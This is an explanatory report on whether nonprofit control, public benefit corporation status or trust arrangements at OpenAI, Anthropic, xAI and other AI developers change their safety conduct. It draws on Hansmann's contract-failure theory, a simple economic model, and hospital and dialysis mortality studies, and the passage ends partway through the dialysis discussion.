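# Do nonprofit structures change how frontier AI developers behave on safety?

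## Who owns and controls the main AI developers

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Most belong to shareholders in the usual way, but two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, are partial exceptions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still appoints the directors of its business. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a for-profit company, but trustees with no financial stake in it elect most of its board. The people who set up these arrangements wanted someone other than investors to have a say when profit and safety conflict. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable arrangement.

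Would a developer that answers to a nonprofit delay a possibly dangerous model longer than one that answers to ordinary shareholders? Suppose each has finished a model that would earn a great deal of money, but that its own testers think might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Three more months of work would settle most of their doubt, but the developer would lose customers to a rival.

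A developer's legal form can only affect whether it releases a dangerous model when the release would profit the owners and put most of the risk on other people. If a disaster would also ruin the company, even a purely selfish owner would hold the model back, so such cases are a poor test of whether legal form matters. Where it does matter, it could work by changing what directors may consider, or who can replace or sue them.

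### The legal forms, from the tightest to the loosest

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a ban called the nondistribution constraint. It has no shareholders, so in most cases the sitting directors choose their successors. The directors owe their duties to the organisation and its purpose. At OpenAI, they also owe these duties to the public that the purpose is meant to serve, according to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company. Members of that public cannot normally sue, so the state attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

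In 2019 OpenAI wrote that no existing legal structure let it raise billions of dollars while still serving its mission, so it invented the capped-profit company, in which investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple and the excess went to the nonprofit. Irpan (2020), an outsider, wrote in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that the nonprofit's board managed the company, only a minority of that board could hold stakes in it, and investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's principles above profit. Because the nonprofit ran the business directly, an attorney general who supervised the nonprofit could also oversee decisions inside the business.

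On 28 October 2025, OpenAI gave up that form for a looser one, a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. The company, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* describes. That description omits the shareholders' power to remove directors. Two-thirds of them can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's original plan.

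On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and the memorandum expressly forbids them to weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On all other matters, they balance the mission with other interests, including those of stockholders. Not For Private Gain criticizes the inclusion of lobbying among these other matters. There is no cap on the profits shareholders can receive. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The attorneys general retain some power over the company through the nonprofit and through the agreements themselves. California can take a dispute over its memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission.

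How much this control matters depends on who exercises it, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At the start, the only exception was Zico Kolter, a non-voting observer on the company's board. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation committee that can require safeguards or halt a model release. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Foundation also has its own financial interest, since it holds shares and a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain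 raises the concern that this rewards speed.

Anthropic is a PBC without a nonprofit parent. Its check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the founders hold a majority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders receives one share with 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits, which go to ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that this share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. All the directors have the same duty to balance money, mission and the people affected, and Anthropic has no clause like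 OpenAI's that excludes money from decisions about safety.

OpenAI has the stricter duty, but its controlling body has billions at stake, while Anthropic has a weaker duty and the trustees who elect directors have nothing to gain. It is unclear which arrangement should constrain the company more. A strict duty has little effect if nobody on the board wants to apply it, and disinterested trustees can act only through the directors they choose.

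In a plain PBC, without a nonprofit or a trust, shareholders elect the whole board. Directors still have the balancing duty, but it is lenient in Delaware, where OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both chartered. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. They satisfy the balancing duty with any informed and disinterested decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

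The difference between those two thresholds is enormous. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in 2026, after the company had filed for a public offering but before it had held one. Two per cent of that is about $17 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so a campaign group with a few rich supporters could now buy enough shares to sue, as could a fund that thinks the company spends too much on safety. Neither would be likely to win, because the legal standard is so lenient.

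An ordinary corporation has the same shareholder elections as a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its directors have no duty to balance stockholders' interests against a public benefit. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's note from the year Delaware created the form, gives the traditional rule that directors must maximise value for stockholders. In practice, an ordinary corporation can still be cautious about releasing a profitable model if its controllers want it to be, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, and a board can nearly always argue that a scandal would cost more than a delay. The PBC form makes such caution easier to defend but does not require it.

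### The developers in December 2026

xAI has moved through several of these forms in a short time. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada PBC, and it dropped that status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts from state records that CNBC found. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it, as reported by Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an ordinary Texas corporation in which a class of ten-vote shares elects most of the board, and Musk holds enough of them to control the outcome. The owner may change again: the boards of SpaceX and Tesla have formed committees to explore a merger, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*.

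The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, trains smaller models and publishes them openly. It is not a frontier developer, but the table includes it as an example of a full nonprofit because none of the five frontier developers listed is still one.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the directors | What directors must weigh on a safety question | Who may receive profits |
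|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | The OpenAI Foundation | The mission only | Shareholders, including the Foundation |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC with a trust | The LTBT elects four of seven; the founders' share dominates the vote for the other three | Returns, public benefit and those affected, in balance | Shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the ten-vote shares | Shareholders' interests | Alphabet's shareholders |
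| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Shareholders' interests | Shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Elon Musk controls the vote | Shareholders' interests | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | No shareholders; a nonprofit board governs | Its charitable purpose | Nobody |

*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, counts Anthropic among "nonprofit enterprises", along with IKEA and most universities. Their category includes for-profit businesses that nonprofits own and control. Anthropic fits it badly because the LTBT's share carries no economic rights and the company can pay its surplus to shareholders, including its founders.

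Whatever the companies' legal form, founders at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX hold special shares that give them far more votes than their money alone would buy. OpenAI is the exception in the table, since no founder's shares can elect a director there. At a founder-controlled company, impatient shareholders mostly can't push a reluctant board towards release. Anthropic says its outside investors generally cannot affect the result of any vote, though they can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares or declining to buy more.

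None of these bodies makes the everyday decision to release a model. Stokel-Walker explains that at OpenAI an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the SSC can step in. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to make that decision. Legal form therefore acts indirectly, through a veto that may go unused and through the executives' knowledge that a board could replace them.

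### What counts as safety behaviour

Safety behaviour means what a developer observably does about risk. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, letting outsiders test them, delaying or cancelling releases, and restricting who can use a model or what it will do for them. It also includes disclosing incidents, even embarrassing ones that nobody else would have discovered, and keeping published commitments after they become burdensome. Many of those commitments are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

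Mission statements are much weaker evidence of concern for safety than acts that give up revenue or a lead over a rival. A developer that cares about safety will publish a mission statement, but so will one that only wants to hire people who care, because doing so requires almost no sacrifice. A company indifferent to safety has reason to avoid acts that do require one. However, some apparent sacrifices give up little. A company short of computing power may restrict a model it could not have served to everyone anyway, and a dramatic warning about a product's powers can also advertise it. The strongest evidence would be cases in which management wanted to release a model and someone with legal power over management stopped it.

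### Three possible answers

If legal form changes behaviour, a developer's conduct should shift after its legal form does, even with the same people in charge, and nonprofit boards and trustees should sometimes use their powers against the executives' wishes. OpenAI is the best case to study because it has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation within ten years.

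Alternatively, a developer's legal form may only reflect its founders' values. People who worry about AI risk may choose unusual structures but would have been cautious without them. Any difference between developers would then be a selection effect that comes from who chose each form, not from the form's rules. Hwang and Lund's theory allows for this, since they argue that purpose helps explain why founders choose the nonprofit form. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit (O'Brien and Beaty 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*), then started xAI as a PBC and now runs it inside an ordinary corporation. If xAI behaved the same before and after it stopped being a PBC in May 2024, that status had little effect. The effect of Anthropic's structure is harder to isolate because the people who designed its trust are still there. The writer Mowshowitz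 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as their special share lasts, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. While that holds, good conduct at Anthropic could come from the founders' values or from the trust.

The remaining answer is that competition pushes all developers towards the same conduct, whatever their charters require, because a developer that waits loses customers, staff and investors to one that does not. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign of this, because the company will bring in outside evaluators by itself but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. To address this problem, OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly,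 AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI does. The attorneys general had the company readopt the Charter in 2025, but Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

More than one of these answers could be right. For instance, a legal form might slow the changes that competition causes in a developer's behavior without preventing them. Five frontier developers are too few for a comparison to settle the question, especially since the founders chose the legal forms themselves. There are far more hospitals and colleges to compare, and in both fields nonprofits and for-profits have sold similar services for decades, but they haven't faced decisions about releasing frontier models.

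## Why a ban on paying out profits might make an organisation more trustworthy

The founder of a nonprofit gives up the right to take its profits. Economists have argued that this can be good business as well as altruism, because some buyers will only trust a seller who cannot keep the money it saves by cheating them.

The leading version of this idea comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 paper *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. He began from the textbook view that profit-seeking firms serve buyers well if the buyers can compare what is on offer, agree on terms, and tell afterwards whether they got what they paid for. He used the term "contract failure" for markets where buyers cannot judge what they receive, so ordinary contracts do not protect them. A dishonest owner there can charge the full price, deliver less than she promised and keep the difference. The managers of a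 nonprofit can also deliver less, but the nondistribution constraint stops them from paying themselves the savings, so they have less reason to do it.

### Three kinds of buyer who cannot check

*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) restated the theory through three cases. The simplest is a purchase for someone else. A profit-seeking rival to the aid charity CARE might offer to send a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor would never meet the children and would have no easy way to learn whether any milk arrived, so the owners could send less and keep the money. It is odd to describe a donor as a kind of buyer, but someone who gives to the Red Cross does expect disaster relief in return, and the directors are not free to spend the money as they like.

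The next case is a public good, which costs little more to provide to many people than to one and is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Heart research and listener-supported radio are examples. A listener who sends a radio station fifty dollars can hear that it is still broadcasting, but she can't tell whether her money added anything to the programmes. She has to trust the station, which is easier if it is barred from paying out profits.

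Hansmann's remaining case is complex personal services, such as nursing homes, day care, hospitals and education. The customer receives the service but cannot judge it well. A nursing home patient may be too ill to notice poor care, let alone move elsewhere.

A nonprofit may still pay reasonable salaries, so the constraint protects buyers only if the law also blocks other ways of taking money out. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) lists among these ways excessive pay, deals between the organisation and its own directors, and a division of its assets when it closes. Hansmann wanted the law to forbid them all. He also accepted that a nonprofit might be run less efficiently without a profit motive, as Hwang and Lund point out in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, but he claimed that buyers will sometimes accept the waste in return for the protection.

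### The argument as a model

*Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model in which even a completely self-interested founder may choose to start a nonprofit.

In a simple model, a founder sells one item to one buyer. The buyer pays a price P before the founder chooses the quality, q. No contract can fix q, because no court could verify it. Producing quality q costs c(q), and each further unit of quality costs more than the one before. If the founder promised quality q* and delivers less, she is worse off by b for every unit of the shortfall, perhaps through guilt or a loss of reputation that does not show up immediately in her profits.

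If she owns a for-profit firm, she keeps the surplus as cash and ends up with:

P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

The seller chooses quality, q, after the buyer has paid. Cutting quality slightly saves her the marginal cost c′(q) per unit, but she loses b per unit through guilt or damage to her reputation. She keeps cutting until the two are equal, at c′(q) = b.

The manager of a nonprofit can only spend the surplus inside the organisation, for instance on a nicer office or a favourite project. A dollar spent that way is worth less to her than a dollar of her own, so the model multiplies the surplus by a factor d, which is below 1:

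d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

She stops cutting quality when d × c′(q) = b, or equivalently c′(q) = b/d. Because d is below 1, b/d is larger than b, so the nonprofit delivers higher quality.

Suppose c(q) = q²/2, so that the marginal cost is q, and suppose b = 1 and d = 0.5. Quality is then 1 in the for-profit and 2 in the nonprofit. If the promised quality was 3, both cheat, but the nonprofit's shortfall is half as large.

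Buyers in the model cannot see quality, but they understand the incentives and pay for what they expect to get. If they pay 3 for each unit of quality they expect, the founder faces this choice:

| | Quality | Price | Production cost | Surplus | What the surplus is worth to her | Cost of breaking her promise | What she is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
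| Nonprofit | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

She does better with the nonprofit, even though she values its surplus at only half. If she owned a for-profit and promised quality 2 at a price of 6, buyers would not believe her, because she would deliver quality 1 once they had paid. The result depends on how much buyers care about the hidden quality. If they would pay only 4 for quality 2, the nonprofit would leave her with nothing and she would choose the for-profit. At a price of 5, she would do equally well with either. A commentary from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE) describes the trade-off similarly, with a nonprofit's managers having less incentive to keep costs down but also less to skimp where buyers cannot see.

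Under the formula b/d, a ban on paying out profits multiplies the effect of whatever scruples a manager already has. If the manager feels no guilt and has no reputation to lose, b is zero and so is quality, whether or not the organisation is a nonprofit.

Glaeser and Shleifer also show that unrestricted donations would go to nonprofits even without tax advantages. One explanation is that once a gift has paid for a nice office, the manager values a further dollar inside the organisation less. If this lowers d from 0.5 to 0.4, quality in the example rises from 2 to 2.5. The owner of a for-profit would keep the same gift for herself and still deliver a quality of 1.

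The argument so far assumes a single sale. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends the model to repeated dealings and finds that founders prefer for-profit status wherever a reputation can be sustained. An owner who fears losing next year's customers already has a reason to be honest, so she gains little by giving up her profits. *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (Choi, 2014) also considers repeated dealings but is more favourable to nonprofits. In Choi's theory, customers punish a cheating seller by refusing to deal with it, and the punishment can be shorter for a nonprofit, presumably because its managers had less to gain from cheating. That makes the form attractive even to a founder who only wants money. Both results require customers to find out about the cheating eventually.

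### Objections to the theory

Ellman, a law professor who had helped to draft California's nonprofit code of 1979, objected that Hansmann treats donors and customers alike. A donor pays for something that happens elsewhere and needs to know the money was not stolen. The members of a social club or a trade association can see what they are getting and formed a nonprofit to solve some other problem, so Ellman argued that the law should give them a different structure. On this view, contract failure helps explain charities that depend on gifts, but not nonprofits that serve their own customers.

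He seems right about the clubs, since a golfer can see the state of the course. But the nursing home patient is also a customer, and she can't judge her care much better than the donor can judge whether the milk was delivered. Whether buyers can check what they get matters more than whether they are donors or customers, although donors almost never can.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, makes a more basic objection. It argues that comparing a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's is a mistake, because each manager weighs cheating against honesty, and both find that poor quality means lower costs and less work. Someone who can gain fifty dollars by cutting a corner will do so even if someone else could gain a hundred. Both managers will therefore cheat, and since buyers can see prices but not quality,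 the price will fall until neither seller can afford to offer anything but the lowest quality.

In the model, this is right if b is zero, because quality then falls to the minimum under both forms. If b is positive, the size of the gain matters. A manager stops cutting quality when the guilt or harm to her reputation from the next cut would outweigh the savings, and she reaches that point earlier if she values the savings less. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether managers' scruples or concern for their reputations are strong enough to restrain them.

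If high quality mainly takes effort rather than money, a ban on paying out profits gives buyers almost no protection. The factor d reduces the value of money that a manager cannot take home, but an afternoon off is worth the same to her in a nonprofit as in a for-profit company.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* also disputes that nonprofit status can work as a signal. A good signal must cost dishonest sellers more than honest ones, but an incompetent and untrustworthy provider has few profits to give up, so it loses less by becoming a nonprofit than an honest provider would. Similarly, an AI developer gives up little by promising to forgo profits before it has any. OpenAI was a pure nonprofit until 2019, three years before it released ChatGPT.

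Some evidence also suggests that buyers take little notice of whether a seller is a nonprofit. Hwang and Lund doubt that patients look at who owns a hospital, since patients care more about how near it is, whether their doctor works there and whether it takes their insurance. They also cite a 2008 analysis in which Anup Malani and Guy David studied nonprofits that mention their status in advertising and argued against the idea that the status signals quality. If buyers do not notice nonprofit status, they will not pay extra for it, and the founder in the model has no selfish reason to choose it.

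Hwang and Lund object that nonprofits thrive even where buyers can easily judge the product. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and foundations or trusts also control IKEA, Carlsberg and Hershey. Buyers can judge a chocolate bar without a legal guarantee. Even for colleges, one of Hansmann's own examples, parents can now consult rankings and advisers.

Hwang and Lund propose that a sincere purpose can take the place of shareholders. It gives managers a basis for settling trade-offs and staff a reason to work hard for less money, and those staff may then resist managers who stray from it. The nondistribution constraint still matters in this account because it reassures employees that their effort will not end up as somebody's dividend. Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms in which a clear purpose was associated with better financial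 results, including on the stock market. Firms with a share price have shareholders, however, so the study cannot show what a nonprofit adds. It also measured financial success rather than safety, and a well-motivated workforce could just as easily build a dangerous model faster.

Hansmann conceded part of this in later work with Steen Thomsen on Danish companies owned by foundations, accepting that reassuring customers has little to do with why those foundations exist. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested instead that a founder hands control to a foundation because she has no other way to bind the people who will run the company after her death. That is still a kind of contract failure, with the founder in the position of the buyer who cannot check what she is getting. But it does not explain why such companies do well, which Hwang and Lund set out to do. Both theories can be true, since Hansmann's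 is about why outsiders would trust a nonprofit and Hwang and Lund's is about how it survives without shareholders.

### Who is buying safety from an AI developer?

To apply this argument to a frontier AI developer, one has to decide who the buyer is. The obvious candidate is the person or company that pays to use the model. Some of what users buy is certainly hidden from them, as it is from a doctor's patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may not be able to tell a good answer from a confident bad one, and she can't check what the company does with her messages.

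But she can cancel her subscription and try a rival the same afternoon, and outsiders constantly test and compare the leading models. Hwang and Lund recount that Hansmann used a similar argument to explain why there were no nonprofit drug companies in 1980: patients can't judge drugs well, but each purchase is small and switching is easy. There are several nonprofit drug companies now, so his argument was not conclusive. Contract failure between AI developers and their users is probably real but fairly mild, and reputation should correct much of it.

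Frontier developers' safety policies mostly address what economists call externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. For example, a model could help a paying customer carry out a serious cyberattack. Safeguards make the product worse for that customer. Other customers lose nothing from the attack unless they are among its targets, and most of the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

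Hidden quality and harm to third parties are easy to confuse, because in both cases the developer can get away with doing too little. Better information would solve only the first problem. If every customer could read and fully understand a developer's internal test results, contract failure would disappear, since customers would refuse to pay for a model that was worse than promised. But they would still have no reason to pay for the safety of people they have never met.

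In the same model, let q now stand for the safety of strangers, and let the manager's personal cost b be what she feels about putting them at risk. The formulas for q do not change, so a nonprofit would still choose 2 and a for-profit 1. But customers do not care about strangers' safety, so the price stays at 3 whichever form the founder picks. The for-profit still leaves her with 0.5. The nonprofit now has a surplus of only 1, which is worth 0.5 to her, and subtracting the personal cost of 1 leaves her with minus 0.5.

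This holds whatever numbers are chosen, as long as the organisation covers its costs. The owner of a for-profit could always pick the same level of safety as the manager of a nonprofit, feel the same about it, and keep the whole surplus instead of a fraction. So a nonprofit form can still make a developer safer for strangers if the people in charge mind hurting them, but selling AI gives a founder no selfish reason to adopt the form for that purpose, and once she has adopted it she has a selfish reason to abandon it.

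Some customers might pay more for a developer they consider responsible. Hwang and Lund describe the "warm glow" that people get from buying from a company with a purpose. But someone who pays extra for the safety of strangers is donating the extra money and, like other donors, doesn't know what it achieved.

Contract failure therefore applies to harm to third parties only where somebody has decided to pay for safety on everyone's behalf. Such safety is a public good, since a developer that prevents an AI-assisted pandemic protects people who never paid it. OpenAI closely fitted Hansmann's description in its first years. Donations funded it, including about $45 million from Elon Musk, according to Hwang and Lund, and no donor could have observed whether another million dollars made AI any safer. The theory explains why such donors would want a nonprofit, but it gives no reason to expect enough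 of them, since people can benefit from safety without paying for it.

### What the ban does not stop

Even for donors, the nondistribution constraint offers limited protection. It forbids the theft in the dried milk example, where the owners keep the money. But someone who gives to an AI nonprofit for safety has a different worry, that its directors will spend every dollar in good faith on building a larger model sooner, and the constraint permits this.

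The ban may not even make such spending less tempting. The model assumes that a manager values a dollar kept inside the nonprofit less than a dollar of her own, which is plausible when the money goes on office furniture. But a director who believes that more computing power will help bring the benefits of AI to humanity may value that dollar almost as much as her own, or more. When d is near 1, b/d is hardly larger than b, and the nonprofit behaves much like a for-profit. This is more likely when the mission is broad, because the director can use it to justify releasing an AI model as easily as delaying one.

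The ban also does not remove the non-financial rewards of a release. The fame of being first and the influence over the rest of the industry are as attractive in a nonprofit as in an ordinary company.

The ban's effect also depends on whom it covers. At OpenAI it binds the Foundation, but current and former employees hold shares in the company below it. An employee with shares owns part of each extra dollar of profit, so we can't use d to predict how she will behave. At Anthropic only the trustees have no financial stake. In both companies the softer incentives apply to people at the top who can intervene, while many of those who build the models stand to gain from their sale. A cap on investors' profits works differently, because investors still want every dollar below the cap.

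Competition limits what even a well-meaning nonprofit can do. *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser, 2002) argues that nonprofits tend to drift towards serving their own workers because their boards answer to hardly anyone outside the organisation, and that the main check on this is the need to compete in outside markets. This check is useful when a hospital wastes money on its staff, but it also makes it harder for an AI developer to be cautious. If rivals pushed the price in the example down to 1, the for-profit could still cover its production cost of 0.5, but a nonprofit that insisted on quality 2 would lose 1 on every sale. It would have to lower its standards, find donors or close.

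### What the theory predicts

If Hansmann is right, we should expect developers to be nonprofits while donors pay for safety, and to loosen that structure as customers and investors become the main source of money. OpenAI's history fits, but this is weak evidence, because a company that needed billions of dollars would have had to loosen its structure anyway. Anthropic fits less well, because its founders set up a trust even though they were raising money from investors and selling to customers, most of whom had no obvious reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A wish to bind their successors, which Hansmann and Thomsen saw in Danish founders, explains the trust better than a wish to reassure buyers.

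The theory also implies that the nonprofit form should matter most in work that outsiders cannot see. A nonprofit-controlled developer and a shareholder-owned one might have similar published test scores, which customers can compare. But the nonprofit-controlled developer should do more of the testing whose absence nobody would notice, and disclose more incidents that nobody would have discovered. If leaks or inspections showed that it cut such work as readily as its rivals when a launch was at stake, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The difference should also be larger when a developer has money to spare or a comfortable lead, and smaller when rivals are close behind.

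Careful conduct alone would not show whether the nonprofit structure was responsible for it. In the model, a nonprofit manager with b = 1 and d = 0.5 delivers quality 2, and so does a for-profit owner who cares twice as much about quality, with b = 2. Outsiders could not tell the two apart. Cases where only one of the two numbers changes are more useful. Only d changes when the same executives gain or lose a personal stake in the profits, and only b changes when new people take over an organisation whose rules stay the same.

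## Hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis centres

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the United States treat the same illnesses, often in the same city and paid by the same insurers. Researchers have compared their death rates for decades. Hansmann used hospitals as an example of contract failure, so if a ban on paying out profits protects anyone from hidden cuts in quality, it should protect hospital patients.

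### Do more patients die in for-profit hospitals?

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates* (Devereaux and colleagues, 2002) is the best-known comparison of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. It pooled 14 sets of results from earlier studies of adult patients at private American hospitals. Most of these patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Patients in for-profit hospitals were 1.020 times as likely to die as similar patients in nonprofit ones. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.003 to 1.038.

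In 2024, about 8.8% of the Medicare patients in a sample of nonprofit hospitals died within 30 days of admission, according to *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026). If the risk were 2% higher in for-profit hospitals, about 898 of every 10,000 patients would die there, compared with 880 in nonprofit ones. Given the interval, the 18 extra deaths could be as few as 3 or as many as 33. A hospital with 10,000 such patients a year could not detect the difference in its own records, because its deaths would vary by more than that by chance.

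Of the 14 results behind this average, six showed significantly fewer deaths in nonprofit hospitals, one showed significantly fewer in for-profit hospitals, and seven were inconclusive. A separate study of 1.6 million patients in maternity hospitals found a larger gap, with 9.5% more deaths around birth at for-profits.

Devereaux and colleagues suspected that for-profit hospitals saved money on skilled staff. When researchers in two of the studies compared only hospitals with similar staffing, the extra risk at for-profits fell from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other, as we would expect if thin staffing caused part of the harm.

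### How the same hospitals came to be counted several times

Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, objected to pooling the studies. Devereaux and colleagues described their studies as covering more than 26,000 hospitals, but the United States has fewer than 6,000. Most of the studies drew on the same Medicare records, so the same hospital, and sometimes the same patient, appeared in several of them. Ferguson (2002), in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality*, also pointed out that the 14 sets of results came from only 12 studies.

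When studies share patients, pooling them makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose one study finds 3% more deaths in for-profit hospitals, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. If three more studies of different hospitals also found 3%, pooling all four would halve the margin to 2 points, and chance would become an unlikely explanation. But if the three extra studies used the same patients as the first, they would add no information, and the standard formula would still halve the margin. Any chance event that affected deaths, such as a bad flu season in states with many for-profit hospitals, would also be counted four times.

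They also criticise Devereaux and colleagues for basing margins of error on the number of patients, although ownership is a property of hospitals. A million patients spread over 50 for-profit and 50 nonprofit hospitals would still give only 100 hospitals to compare, and a few badly run ones on either side could create a gap unrelated to ownership.

Eggleston and colleagues tried to explain why 31 studies of patient outcomes disagreed, rather than calculate a new average. Most of the studies found no statistically significant difference between nonprofits and for-profits. Studies of heart conditions tended to find worse results at for-profits, as did studies that ignored patients' other illnesses. Studies that took other illnesses into account mostly found no difference. The gap was also close to zero in studies that used only data from the 1990s onwards, perhaps because competition was making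 hospitals more alike. The later version of *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care* concludes that the answer depends on the data source, the period and the region, although region explained little about patient outcomes in the 2006 draft.

The two teams' evidence conflicts on whether nonprofits treat sicker patients. Four studies in the meta-analysis gave results both before and after adjusting for how ill the patients were, and in all four the adjustment made nonprofits look better. This suggests that nonprofits treat sicker patients, in which case any illness the researchers failed to measure would hide part of the gap in death rates. Eggleston and colleagues found smaller gaps in studies with information on other illnesses, which suggests the opposite, but those studies also tended to use older data and follow patients for less time. The four before-and-after comparisons are better evidence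 because only the adjustment changes. For-profit hospitals probably had slightly higher death rates in the 1980s and early 1990s, but the 2% figure is much less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

Recent data suggest that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals still differ. McHugh and colleagues compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states, using more than 1.17 million Medicare admissions in 2024. After adjusting for patients' conditions, they estimated 48 more deaths per 10,000 surgical patients and 113 more per 10,000 medical patients at for-profit hospitals. Both estimates are well above the 18 per 10,000 implied by the older meta-analysis.

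The for-profit hospitals in this sample were profitable, with an average operating margin of 6.9%, while the nonprofits lost 1.8%. Yet 71% of nurses at the for-profits called their staffing unsafe, compared with 54% at the nonprofits, and McHugh and colleagues attribute 40 to 45% of the extra deaths to staffing. That attribution is less certain than the gap in deaths, because it relies on a survey that averaged fewer than nine nurses per for-profit hospital, and nurses who are unhappy for other reasons may also describe their staffing as unsafe. The data also cover a single year, so they cannot show whether deaths rise when staffing falls.

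### Dialysis centres and nursing homes

Dialysis is more uniform than hospital care, so for-profit and nonprofit providers should be easier to compare. *Mortality at For-Profit Versus Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (2020) pools nine studies covering about 1.16 million patient-years and excludes studies with overlapping data. The odds of death were 7% higher at for-profit centres (interval 4% to 11%).

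Dialysis patients have a high death rate, so 7% higher odds of death at for-profit centres means many extra deaths. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* reports 22 deaths a year per 100 patients at nonprofit centres. If 22% of patients die each year, the higher odds at for-profit centres amount to about 120 extra deaths per 10,000 patients a year.

However, the same paper shows how a gap like this can come from differences between patients. In its data on 400,000 people, patients at nonprofit centres had 4% fewer hospital admissions after the usual adjustments for age, race, sex and time on dialysis. The difference disappeared once the researchers also adjusted for region, how long the owner had held the centre, and whether the patient had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. These results are for admissions, not deaths, but a patient who arrives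 after years without specialist care is also more likely to die.

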